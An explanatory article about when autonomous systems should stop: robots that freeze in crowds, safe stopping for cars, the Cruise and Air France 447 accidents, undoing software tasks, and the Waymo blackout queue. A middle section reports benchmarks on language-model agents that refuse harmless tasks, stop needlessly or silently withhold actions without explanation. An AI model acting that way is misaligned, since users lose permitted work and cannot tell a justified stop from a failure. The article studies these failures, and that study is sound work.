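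An alarm shows that something has changed, but not that the change is harmful. After the most extreme change in the mix, the small model made 7.1% errors at a fixed threshold, which was about as accurate as a user could have hoped. Switching to a stricter threshold after an alarm reduced errors only to 6.5%, while the share of questions answered fell from 89% to 78%. The switch helped more on exam questions from many subjects, where the share of streams with more than 10% errors fell from 98% to 44%. On the digital-assistant requests, that share rose from 20% to 38%, because the model answered fewer requests and the answers it still gave were no safer. An alarm is therefore a good reason to collect and label some new cases before making a permanent change to the threshold.

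### What no method can promise

No method can promise both few false stops and few missed stops without assuming something about the new conditions. Suppose the robot was calibrated only on dry pavements and then meets a shiny grey surface. In one town the surface is wet stone, which is safe, and in another it is ice. The camera images and the calibration data are the same in both towns, so any rule must treat the two surfaces alike. If the robot stops, every stop in the first town is false, and if it drives on, every run in the second town is a missed stop. Choosing at random only divides the errors between the towns.

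A company can always promise either no missed stops, by never letting the robot move, or no false stops, by removing the threshold. This is why the weighted method could remain cautious under the hard shift only by stopping on nearly everything. Careful tuning doesn't solve this either. Lawal and colleagues found that improvements on the old data predicted improvements under the mild shift but had almost no relation to results under the hard one (rank correlation 0.04).

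The missing information has to come from elsewhere, and Lawal and colleagues list three sources: known physical limits, a few labelled measurements from the new conditions, and a decision to stop and let an engineer judge. For the delivery robot, a physical limit could be a speed so low that a slip on ice does no harm. To get a measurement, the robot could test whether the grey surface is ice by gently turning one wheel on it before putting its full weight there.

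## Testing whether an agent freezes in harmless new situations

Before the delivery company launches in a new district, it can test its robot on new situations that its staff already know to be harmless. A robot that stops in most of them will be of little use in the new district, even if its threshold worked well in the old one. Robotics researchers have studied one form of this failure, robots that stand still in crowds, since at least 2010. They have also shown why better predictions don't always solve it.

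### The freezing robot problem

*Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes a failure in robots that plan routes through moving people. The planner predicts where each person will go and looks for a path that avoids everyone. Once the crowd is complex enough, the planner rejects every forward path as unsafe, and the robot freezes or makes needless detours. A workable path usually exists, so most of these stops are unnecessary.

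A planner's predictions get less certain the further ahead they go. In an invented example, two people walk towards the delivery robot along a corridor 4 metres wide, one of them 1 metre from the left wall and the other 1 metre from the right. The planner starts with their exact positions, but the range of positions it predicts for each person grows by half a metre per second to either side. After two seconds, one range covers the left half of the corridor and the other covers the right half. The planner has no path left, although both people would have walked straight on and left a wide gap between them.

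Engineers had tried to solve this by predicting each person's movements more precisely, or by capping the uncertainty in the predictions. Either would help in this corridor, but Trautman and Krause argue that neither prevents freezing in dense crowds. Suppose five people, each half a metre wide, walk abreast down the same corridor. They leave 1.5 metres free, in six gaps of 25 centimetres. A robot 60 centimetres wide can't get through, even if it knows exactly where everyone intends to walk.

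Trautman and Patel, in *Real Time Crowd Navigation From First Principles of Probability Theory*, give the formal version. Let J be the cost of a path, including the risk of collision. No planner can do better on average than one that knows the future and picks the cheapest path:

average cost of the best plan ≥ E[min J(path)]

In a dense crowd, the right-hand side can be prohibitively high if people's paths stay the same whatever the robot does. A more precise forecast only brings the planner closer to that limit, which is already too high.

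People get through such crowds by making room for each other. Trautman and Krause therefore treat the robot as one more member of the crowd and predict everyone's movements jointly, including the small adjustments that open a gap. The robot would also stop freezing if it assumed that everyone would give way to it, but it would then be dangerously aggressive.

### What happened in real and simulated crowds

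Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, tested this in a university cafeteria at lunchtime. Their robot completed 488 runs, each across 6 metres of floor. An operator stopped the robot if it came within a metre of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding the other. The operator had to stop it in 63% of runs with a planner that predicted each person's movement separately, and in 19% with one that modelled cooperation and people's likely destinations. With the first planner, the robot often crept along the walls looking for a safe path.

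The 19% is somewhat too low, because the cooperative planner made a larger share of its runs in thin crowds than the other planner did. Weighting the published counts to give both planners the same mix of crowd densities raises it to about 32%. This makes the cooperative planner about twice as safe as the other, rather than three times as safe, as the paper reports. The operator also walked close to the robot, which probably affected how people behaved.

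A third planner drove straight ahead only when it predicted no collision. It was always safe, but above 0.55 people per square metre it stopped moving forward. People driving the robot by remote control did better than the planners at every density, so many of its stops were probably unnecessary. Above 0.8 people per square metre, the human drivers also found driving extremely hard, so stopping may be reasonable.

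Newer simulations also show that a planner can freeze even when it has every pedestrian's true position and velocity. Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026), in *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, gave this information to ORCA, a standard geometric planner. As the number of simulated pedestrians in a 3-metre square rose from 11 to 21, the share of runs in which ORCA reached the goal without a collision fell from 95% to 75%, and it froze more often. ORCA already assumes that others will help avoid collisions, so a crude model of cooperation isn't enough to prevent freezing.

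A policy that Zhang and colleagues trained by trial and error stood still less than 1% of the time, and its success rate fell only from 96% to 86% as pedestrian density rose. Success meant reaching the goal without a collision. The policy reached the goal in more than 98% of runs, so roughly one run in eight at the highest density included a collision. Its low freezing rate would be misleading without the collision rate. The simulated pedestrians also followed fixed rules, which a policy can learn to exploit.

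Real people don't always make way for robots. In *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance* (Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers built towers of blocks in a 3.5-metre square while a robot drove among them. The researchers tested four ways of predicting the volunteers' movements, as well as no prediction. Lower prediction error did not make the people and robot together more productive. At the American site, the volunteers on average did not avoid the robot and even moved slightly towards collisions. At the French site they made way a little, perhaps because the robot there weighed 227 kilograms instead of 25, although the researchers can't rule out other differences between the sites.

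A planner that relies on cooperation can therefore be wrong about a particular place. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, a 2026 dissertation, notes that planning for the worst case needs no accurate forecast but causes freezing in dense crowds, while planning around people's reactions is efficient until someone behaves unexpectedly. Careful calibration doesn't remove the need to choose between these approaches. *CoCoNav* (2026) points out that calibration determines how much uncertainty to attach to a forecast, but the robot still needs a way to act when the resulting danger zone is too restrictive.

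### A test with four cells

To find out whether an agent freezes needlessly, testers need harmless and hazardous cases in both familiar and new conditions. The table shows invented stop rates for two delivery robots.

| Conditions | Example | Robot A stops | Robot B stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, harmless | Dry pavement at home | 2% | 2% |
| Familiar, hazardous | Car reversing from a known driveway | 30% | 90% |
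| New, harmless | Red-brick pavement | 85% | 10% |
| New, hazardous | Open trench | 90% | 90% |

Robot A stops almost as often on red brick as at a trench, but a tester who tried only new hazards would rate it equal to Robot B. If the test has equal numbers of harmless and hazardous new cases, 51% of Robot A's stops in new conditions are justified, compared with 90% of Robot B's. Both percentages would be much lower in ordinary use, where hazards are rare.

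The familiar cases help explain the fault. Robot A ignores most familiar hazards and stops at nearly everything new, so its score measures novelty and hardly responds to danger. Loosening its threshold would let it cross the red brick but also drive past most trenches. A robot with high stop rates in all four cells might simply have too strict a threshold. Testers should therefore repeat the test at several thresholds, because they can't tell from one setting whether a better one exists.

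The harmless and hazardous cases should come in matched pairs that differ in one respect, such as a plank lying flat on the pavement and the same plank across a hole. The robot must be able to detect the difference. If its camera can't tell wet stone from ice and it has no other way to check, that pair mostly tests the sensor, not the threshold. The company can label the harmless cases by having a person drive the robot through each one by remote control.

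Testers should also count extreme slowness as freezing. A robot that creeps along a wall or takes five minutes to cross ten metres has frozen for practical purposes. Comparing its time with a human driver's would show this.

Small tests can detect large differences. If a robot stops in 5 of 50 harmless new cases, its true stop rate is probably between 3% and 22%, which is precise enough to tell Robot B from Robot A. Telling a rate of 85% from one of 90% would take nearly 700 cases in each cell, but a robot with either rate needs a better score anyway.

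The test situations have to be ones the agent was not trained or tuned on. Zhang and colleagues trained their policy with up to 16 pedestrians, then made a version without the cap on how many neighbours it took as input. With 15 pedestrians, both versions succeeded in about 95% of runs. With 17, the original succeeded in 94% and the uncapped version in 25%. A test using only familiar crowd sizes would not have shown this difference. For the same reason, engineers who tune a robot on a set of unfamiliar pavements need a fresh set for the next test.

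### Auditing stops after the fact

A test covers only the situations somebody thought of. Once the robots are in service, the company can also take a random sample of real stops and estimate what would have happened if the robot had carried on. The company can do this by replaying the recording, simulating the scene or asking an expert, but each method can give the wrong answer.

Replay works best for software. An engineer restores a copy of the files and accounts as they were before the stop, turns off the caution threshold and lets the agent continue. The replay can still mislead if the copy leaves out something that mattered, such as a colleague who was editing the same file. Replay is less reliable for a robot in a crowd, because recorded pedestrians can't step aside. The robot froze in the first place because its planner also treated people as if they wouldn't make way. If the replayed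 robot drives forward, it may "hit" someone who would have moved, and the audit will wrongly count the stop as justified.

Simulated pedestrians can react, but only according to rules that somebody wrote. If they are more polite than real people, as Stratton and colleagues' results suggest they might be, some justified stops will look unnecessary in simulation. Trautman and Patel say simulation can show that a navigation method most likely won't work, but can't prove that it will. Likewise, in an audit, a simulated run without incident is weak evidence that the agent could safely have continued.

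Experts reviewing a robot's stops can notice things that no simulator includes, such as a child about to let go of a parent's hand. But they usually know that nothing bad happened, and this can make a stop look unnecessary, even though a well-judged stop also ends without harm. The company should therefore show them only what the robot had recorded up to the moment it stopped. It should also include moments when the robot kept going, so that the experts can find cases where it should have stopped.

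If few stops were justified, even good reviewers will overcount the justified ones. Suppose 10 of 1,000 stops were justified, and reviewers misjudge one in ten of both the justified and the unjustified stops. They would mark 9 of the 10 justified stops as justified, along with 99 of the 990 unjustified ones, for a total of 108. A second, independent review of those 108 would remove many of these errors.

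Written criteria make reviews more consistent. *LHAW* (2026), which studies how agents handle long tasks with missing information, includes a checklist for judging the questions agents ask. It flags questions that repeat earlier ones, questions about information already in the task, and sets of three or more questions that improve the result too little to justify asking that many. The researchers had removed the information themselves, so they knew which questions were necessary. A company auditing real tasks would have to work that out from the user's instructions.

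Where these methods give different results, the company can have an employee take the robot back and drive it through the same place by remote control. This is slow, and the place may have changed, but it doesn't depend on an imagined outcome.

### Language-model agents that stop needlessly

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a four-cell test for software agents, with a set of 263 paired tasks. The agent should act in one version of each task. For the other version, the researchers changed a single detail, such as deleting a necessary fact or making two records conflict, so that the agent should refuse or ask. An agent that always acts or always stops gets no pair right. The tasks ran in simulated workplaces, where the researchers could check the log to see whether the agent had sent an email or moved money.

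| Model | Stopped when it should have | Failed when it should have acted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.0% | 23.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.4% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.6% | 8.3% |
| Average of 17 models | 59.1% | 19.4% |

The last column is an upper limit on false stops because it also includes tasks that a model attempted but got wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 each got both versions right in about 59% of pairs, the best result among models available by May 2026, but Opus was much more likely to stop. Gemini 3 Flash failed to act about as rarely as Gemini 3.1 Pro but missed far more of the necessary stops, so it was worse at telling the two versions apart.

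Missed stops were the larger problem on average. The models also stopped no more reliably when a task would change something, such as deleting a file, than when it only called for a report. The test doesn't vary how familiar a task is, so it can't show whether false stops become more common in new settings.

In 18% of the runs where stopping was right, the agent silently withheld the action, neither refusing nor asking for clarification. A user who gets no explanation can't tell a sensible stop from a crash, and may tell the agent to try again.

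There is less evidence on needless questions. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) found that AI assistants mostly asked too few questions. Their average score for asking clarifying questions was 24%, although the newest models scored between 62% and 81%. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) reports that models guided by instructions alone tended to ask about every query or ask questions too vague to help. A model that asks every time will do well on a test made up only of unclear requests, so the test needs clear requests too.

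An agent also doesn't need to ask about every unclear request. Suppose a user wants a meeting "early or near the office", and one available slot is both. The agent should book it, because it doesn't matter which preference is stronger. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests models on problems like this about meetings, apartments and sharing out objects. The models could recognise when a request needed a question or a change to its constraints, but they still intervened when an acceptable action was already available. An agent whose caution threshold is based on uncertainty about the user's wishes would make the same mistake. The score should depend on whether that uncertainty changes what the agent ought to do.

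Other agents from the same months hardly stop. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) gave agents unanswerable questions and a search tool that could refuse to return results. With the refusals, three smaller models declined to answer 84% of the questions, up from 24%, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 declined only 3%. A company can't infer from a model's general ability or release date whether it will stop too often or too rarely.

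Researchers have been measuring refusals of harmless requests for longer than they have been testing whether agents freeze. The benchmarks XSTest and OR-Bench count how often a chatbot turns down prompts that only look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. *AgentBoundary* (2026), a newer benchmark for agents with tools, notes that these tests examine only replies. These tests can't show whether an agent takes permitted actions and avoids forbidden ones.

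Earlier refusals in a conversation can also make a model refuse harmless tasks. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) gave models ordinary tasks after showing them examples of earlier refusals. With 20 examples, Llama 3.1 8B refused 14.8% of the ordinary tasks, up from none. Gemma 4 4B's refusal rate rose from 15.7% to 20.8%, while Qwen3 30B's stayed below 1%. These are fairly small models, but the result suggests testing agents partway through long sessions as well as at the start. Otherwise, a test could miss false stops caused by earlier, justified ones.

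These refusals are only an analogy for stops caused by uncertainty. Models usually refuse because training taught them to avoid certain content, and they may do so with complete confidence. When *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) sorted one model's responses to harmful requests by the reason given, 84% were refusals that cited only the harmful content, and under 2% cited only a lack of the tools needed. A needless refusal is probably the same content rule wrongly applied to a harmless request. Matched pairs of harmless and harmful requests can reveal this error, but loosening an uncertainty threshold wouldn't fix it. The developer would have to change the rule or the training examples behind it.

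## Choosing what the system does when it stops

Stopping has its own risks. A delivery robot that stops on a cycle path can make a cyclist crash, and another driver may run into a car that stops on a motorway.

### Adding harm to the cost of a stop

In the examples of Chow's rule so far, the cost of a stop has been mostly delay. A fuller version is

C_s = D + q × H

where D is the cost of the delay, q is the chance that stopping causes harm that carrying on would not have caused, and H is the size of that harm. In an invented example, the delay costs 2 and there is a 1% chance of harm worth 500, so a stop costs 2 + 5 = 7. If a mistake costs 100, the threshold moves from 2% to 7%.

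The cost varies from place to place, as in this table (also invented).

| Where the robot stops | Chance that stopping causes harm | Cost of a stop | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide pavement | 0.1% | 2.5 | 2.5% |
| Busy cycle path | 1% | 7 | 7% |
| Halfway across a road | 10% | 52 | 52% |

Halfway across a road, the robot should carry on unless its next movement is more likely than not to be a mistake. This looks reckless, partly because the table rates a mistake at 100 everywhere. A mistake among moving cars would be worse, and rating it at 1,000 would lower the threshold to about 5%. Either way, the robot should resolve its uncertainty at the kerb, before it starts to cross, because stopping there does little harm.

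A safer fallback also lets the company be more cautious. If a flashing light halves the chance that a cyclist hits the stopped robot, the expected loss from a stop on the cycle path is 4.5 and the threshold falls to 4.5%. But a company that wants fewer stops can exaggerate q to raise the threshold, so it should support its figure with evidence, such as a count of cyclists who swerve around stopped robots.

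### What counts as a safe stop for a car

Vehicle engineers call the end point of a fallback a minimal risk condition. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), which defines the levels of driving automation, describes it as "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. A level 4 car must be able to reach this condition by itself, while a level 3 car may rely on a person to take over.

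A halt in a live traffic lane can meet this definition, because a note to the definition allows the car to stop in its current path. But it may still defeat the purpose, since a stationary car in moving traffic can make a crash more likely. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the risk doesn't have to be minimal, despite the name.

The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith describes a further problem in a 2022 article for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. If the minimal risk condition is whatever the car can manage at the time, every car that can stop reaches it. A car that can only stop in its lane would then count as level 4, although engineers have long used such a car as the standard example of level 3.

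Smith proposes two terms. The "attainable" condition is the best the automated driver can do in its present state. The "expected" condition is the best a fully working one could do with the same vehicle on the same road. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, or a blizzard blocks a narrow road, both conditions may be a halt in the lane. If a collision with a deer destroys the car's sensors, the attainable condition may still be a halt in the lane, but the expected one is a stop on the shoulder. Halting may then be the right choice, but Smith would count it as a failure of the automated driver. He concedes that it is hard to say where the automated driver ends and the vehicle begins. A brake actuator, for example, could belong to either.

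Under his proposal, a car would be expected to stop outside active lanes unless its condition or the road prevented it. This is a sensible default, but the best stopping place also depends on speed and on what has failed. *Minimal risk condition*, an entry in the vocabulary of the British standards body BSI, gives the examples of a car with a minor sensor fault on a highway, which might move to the hard shoulder, and a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar, which might halt at once. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024) sets out principles for choosing a manoeuvre to suit the situation. A car that chooses this way needs to identify its situation correctly, which a driverless taxi in San Francisco failed to do.

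### The Cruise robotaxi that pulled over

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi braked, hit her at about 18.6 mph and stopped with her underneath. Less than a tenth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

A root-cause analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent, published by Cruise (2024), found that the taxi's software chose its response to a collision partly by where the car was hit. Just before the impact, the pedestrian was so close to the car that its lidar could detect only her raised leg. The software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi tried to pull over instead of making an emergency stop. It was already in the outermost lane, where a pull-over is meant to end, but it kept moving because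 its map mislabelled the edge of that lane. The taxi dragged her until a mismatch between its wheel speeds triggered a different fallback. Without that fallback, it might have gone on for up to 100 feet.

Exponent found no hardware or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. It concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on. The software moved the car even though it had just lost track of a pedestrian.

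Suppose, for illustration, that we score the harm of blocking the lane for five minutes as 10 and the harm of dragging a person as 100,000. Pulling over would then have been worthwhile only if the chance that someone was under the car was below 10/100,000, or 0.01%. Software is very unlikely to have evidence that strong when the car has just hit something it cannot identify.

Koopman argues that the taxi should have waited for Cruise's remote staff. They connected within about five seconds of the impact, when the taxi was already pulling over, so a short wait would have let them see the scene before it moved. He suggests that intense criticism of earlier taxis that had blocked traffic may have influenced the design. If so, pressure against needless stops made the fallback more dangerous, even if nobody changed a threshold.

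Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and said in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) that the updated version would have kept the taxi stationary. It estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven only a little over 5 million miles, so ordinary driving was unlikely to reveal the fault. To find such faults in time, a company has to stage collisions and feed the software wrong readings about where the impact occurred.

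### The autopilot that handed over to a surprised crew

An aircraft can't pull over, so the fallback for an autopilot is usually the crew. On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447 was over the Atlantic, flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French accident investigators (BEA), concludes that ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The measured speeds no longer agreed, and the autopilot disconnected. The captain had left the cockpit about eight minutes earlier. The two copilots failed to control the flight path, and the aircraft stalled. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the speed readings failed, and all 228 people on board died.

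It makes sense for an autopilot to stop when its airspeed readings are unreliable, and the Flight Safety Foundation notes that the flight control system rejected the data as designed. But the same design also switched the controls to a mode with fewer protections against dangerous manoeuvres, so the crew had less help just as they began to fly by hand, at high altitude and in turbulence. While levelling the wings, the pilot at the controls inadvertently pitched the nose up steeply.

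The BEA found that the pilots were "completely surprised", according to the magazine *Flying*. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* quotes the investigators, who described how confusion and failing teamwork made each other worse over the next minute until the crew suffered a "total loss of cognitive control of the situation".

Under Chow's rule, the threshold rises by the error rate of the person who takes over. A company that measures this rate on calm, expected handovers will underestimate it for sudden ones. People also get less practice at a task when a machine does it most of the time, and the machine tends to hand it back when the task is hardest.

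A slower handover would give people time to understand the problem. Under J3016, a level 3 car keeps driving for at least several seconds after it asks a person to take over. An autopilot might hold the aircraft's attitude and engine power steady for a short time while it alerts the crew. Engineers would have to test whether this is safe without a reliable airspeed reading.

The handover should also tell the person what has failed. A delivery robot could send its operator the reason for the stop and the last ten seconds of video. The BEA lists among the causes of the flight 447 crash that the crew did not connect the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure for it. Better information might not have saved the flight, because the BEA also lists the crew's control inputs and their failure to recognise the stall.

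### Software tasks left half done

Stopping partway can also do damage in software. Suppose an agent is transferring 10,000 customer records to a new database and deletes each one from the old database as it goes. If it halts after 6,000, neither database is complete, and a program that reads only one of them will treat thousands of customers as missing. Finishing the transfer or moving the records back would leave the company better off.

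Suppose a mistake in the transfer does 100 units of harm (the figures are again invented). Before the agent starts, stopping causes only a delay, which counts as 2 units, so the threshold is 2%. Halfway through, halting does 22 units of harm because it adds a 10% chance of 200 units to the delay. Undoing the transfer does only 6, so it is now the best fallback and the threshold rises to 6%. The agent should therefore ask its questions before it moves the first record.

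Payments are harder because the agent may not know whether a payment went through, even if it receives an error message. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) explains that an error from a web service doesn't prove that nothing happened. If the agent stops after such an error and somebody restarts it, it may pay twice. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run for long periods, lists duplicated actions after a restart as a known failure.

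The usual way to prevent duplicate payments is to give each payment a unique identifier, so that the provider can recognise a repeat. This works only if the provider records the identifiers and checks new payments against them. Otherwise, the agent should check whether the payment already appears in the account before trying again.

The saga, a database technique from 1987, makes long tasks easier to undo. As *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes it, the programmer splits the task into small transactions and pairs each with an action that reverses its effects. *POLAR* (2026) describes two systems that adapt the idea to language-model agents. SagaLLM writes the reversing actions when it plans the task and runs them in reverse order if the task fails. STRATUS keeps a list of the actions it has taken, and a separate agent undoes them when necessary.

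These methods aren't yet reliable enough to justify tolerating more mistakes. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* argues that SagaLLM's undo step can itself go wrong because it relies on a language model to work out the inputs for its reversing actions. Another agent may also have used the new data before the change is undone. Of the 435 works that *Always-On Agents* examined, only 27 offered any way to roll back.

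Some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be undone. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) therefore classifies actions in advance by whether anything can compensate for them, and requires explicit authorisation when nothing can. *Cordon* (2026) holds back emails, payments and other outside effects until the whole task has passed its checks. If the agent stops before then, it can discard its local changes and nobody outside sees anything.

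Under both approaches, it is better to do the reversible steps first. The agent then learns more about the task while it can still stop without losing much, and takes the irreversible steps when it has the fewest doubts left. This isn't always possible, since some tasks require a deposit or other payment before anything else can happen. *Revisable by Design* (2026) defines a "reversibility ratio" between 0 and 1, which depends on the tools available for a task and is known before the task starts. A company could use this ratio to choose which tasks a person should approve at the outset.

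### Slowing down before stopping

A system can have options between normal operation and a full stop. Suppose the delivery robot can slow down, which halves the chance of a mistake but adds a loss of 0.5. If the chance of a mistake at normal speed is p, the expected loss is 100p for driving on, 0.5 + 50p for slowing down, and 7 for stopping on the cycle path. Slowing down is the best choice when p is between 1% and 13%. Compared with a robot that has a single threshold of 7%, this robot becomes careful at 1% and makes fewer full stops, because it stops only above 13%.

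Slowing down gives a vehicle's sensors more time, and a false alarm delays the vehicle by only a few seconds. On a fast road, though, a slow vehicle can cause a crash. A software agent gains little from working more slowly, but it can work in smaller batches, for example by moving ten records and checking them before it moves more.

### Keeping a backup ready at every step

A backup controller is a simpler program that takes over when the main system can't continue. Its only job might be to bring the robot to the nearest kerb. Because the job is narrow, engineers may realistically be able to verify that the program succeeds from a known set of positions and speeds. The main system is then allowed to take a step only if the backup could still succeed afterwards. A robot under this rule would not start to cross a road unless its backup could finish the crossing or turn back.

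The rule applies even when the uncertainty score is low, so it protects against a system that is confident and wrong. Seo and colleagues' filter for the Jenga-playing arm works similarly but relies on a learned world model. But the robot must decline some steps that would have been fine, and the verification holds only under its assumptions. If the engineers assumed a dry surface, the backup may not stop in time on ice.

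Cruise's cars had a graded set of fallbacks, which included a secondary driving system. A car with a minor fault could finish its trip under stricter limits, but would pull over if the fault was more serious. If the main system partly failed, the secondary system would slow the car to a stop and steer it away from places such as intersections. If the main system failed completely, the car would stop in its lane.

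This arrangement deals with parts that break, but on 2 October the main system was working and misjudged the collision. A backup therefore also needs a trigger that doesn't depend on the main system's diagnosis. For example, a simple rule could keep the car still after any collision until a person has checked around and under it.

### When nobody answers

A fallback that calls for help needs a default in case no help comes. In J3016's default for level 3 cars, the vehicle makes a controlled stop in its path if the person doesn't take over after a prolonged wait. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith asks what a driverless car does while it waits for remote assistance. If it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition, he would call it level 4. If it pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not, level 3 is arguably the better label. He also notes that a remote assistant might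 answer but the car might reject every suggestion, so the default has to cover that case too.

The best default depends on how long an answer usually takes. Suppose the expected harm is 2.5 a minute if the delivery robot waits on the cycle path, and 6 if it moves to the kerb without help. If operators answer within 30 seconds, the expected harm from waiting is at most 1.25, so the robot should wait. If the queue is ten minutes long, the expected harm from waiting is 25, so the robot should move at once. After a collision, the robot should stay where it is however long the queue, because someone may be under the wheels and the expected harm from moving is far higher.

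A software agent can usually wait longer, but it shouldn't treat silence as approval. If an agent has drafted an email to 5,000 customers and nobody has approved it by the deadline, the agent should leave the email unsent and tell its user.

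## Planning for many systems stopping at once

A remote operator can usually answer one robot within seconds. But an event that makes one robot uncertain often makes hundreds of similar robots uncertain in the same hour. The operators then fall behind, and a stop that would have lasted a few seconds can block a street for half an hour.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had hundreds of driverless taxis in the area. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns, but sometimes a car asks a person to confirm that it can go and waits for the answer. Waymo had introduced these checks early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time,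 the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals but sent a burst of requests that Waymo's remote helpers couldn't answer quickly.

Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing to California's public utilities commission. The first traffic signals failed at about noon, and the cars handled them without notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests from the cars rose far above normal and answers slowed. Some cars stood at dark junctions waiting for a reply. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m.

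Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the blackout area. The fleet logged 1,593 stops there of at least two minutes, and in more than 96% of them the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in at least 63 cases, according to San Francisco's county transportation authority, the SFCTA. (The same account mentions over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which seems to confuse stops with cars.)

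The total overstates the trouble at dark signals, because Waymo says it also includes cars held up by ordinary traffic or other drivers' behaviour. Even if all 1,593 stops had happened at dark signals, there would have been fewer than one for every four crossings. But the 96% figure doesn't show how long the cars stood still, since a two-minute stop counts the same as an hour-long one, and Waymo has not published the durations. GSMinfo's *Погасли светофоры — и роботакси замерли*, a Russian-language summary of a Fast Company investigation, cites engineering professor Missy Cummings's estimate that each such delay takes about 20 minutes to resolve, but doesn't explain how she arrived at it.

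### What the city recorded

San Francisco's own figures come from *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency prepared with the city's emergency, fire and police departments. Counting each incident once, however many people reported it, the agency found 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most stops never led to a report, so the 42 can't be compared directly with Waymo's 1,593.

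Emergency dispatchers spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders. One call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. A disabled Waymo car stopped an ambulance on its way to a call, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Another Waymo car held up a city transit vehicle for 41 minutes.

Waymo cars also got in the way of two fire responses, including the one to the substation. Firefighters reached the substation at about 2:20 p.m. and had to move a car that was blocking traffic. The burst of requests didn't come until 5 p.m., so it can't explain every blockage.

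SFMTA is cautious about these records because city staff kept them to run emergency services, and because it is hard to separate the effects of stalled cars from those of the outage itself. Emergency calls rose by about 40% that day, and the large majority were unrelated to driverless cars. The agency also believes its records miss many incidents, because staff put their main duties before paperwork. Waymo knows of two cars that first responders had to move, while the city documented at least four. The ambulance delay is on record, but nobody knows how much of the evening's congestion the cars caused.

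Most of the reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. The cars still had to get back to a depot or find somewhere to park, and many probably had to cross more dark junctions on the way.

### How one cause fills the queue

On an ordinary day, different cars are uncertain for different reasons. Suppose 800 cars each ask for help once per 80 minutes of driving, and the helpers can clear 20 requests a minute. (These figures are invented, though the fleet size resembles San Francisco's.) The cars send 10 requests a minute on average. By chance they send more than 20 in about one minute out of 600, so there is almost no wait. The company might conclude that it has twice the staff it needs.

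Then the power fails, and every car starts to meet dark signals. Each car now asks for help once per 10 minutes of driving. If all 800 kept moving, they would send 80 requests a minute, four times what the helpers can clear. The queue grows until 600 cars are waiting and the 200 still driving send only 20 requests a minute. A new request then has 600 others ahead of it, so its answer takes 30 minutes.

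The general rule needs three numbers. Let N be the number of cars, T the minutes each one drives between requests, and m the number of requests the helpers clear per minute. When N is greater than m × T,

cars standing still = N − m × T

wait in minutes = N / m − T

The table shows how much different changes would help.

| Situation | Cars standing still | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Blackout as described | 600 | 30 minutes |
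| 100 more cars | 700 | 35 minutes |
| Half as many requests per car | 400 | 20 minutes |
| Twice as many helpers | 400 | 10 minutes |
| Half the requests and twice the helpers | Few | Under a minute |

Once all the helpers are busy, every extra car ends up stopped. This may be why Waymo's checks worked in its early deployment and failed with a larger fleet. The queue also builds quickly, reaching about 240 cars after five minutes and 380 after ten in the example.

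A real queue can be worse than the formula predicts, because the formula ignores cars that block each other. During the blackout, six Waymo cars blocked one junction at Fisherman's Wharf and seven blocked a road at Alamo Square, according to GSMinfo. A car at the back of such a group can't move even if a helper answers it first. Smith speculates that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can produce spiralling delays, longer than a shortage of helpers alone would cause. He adds that a company may have difficulty clearing the jam if it treats each car separately instead of the fleet as one system.

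### The system failure in Wuhan

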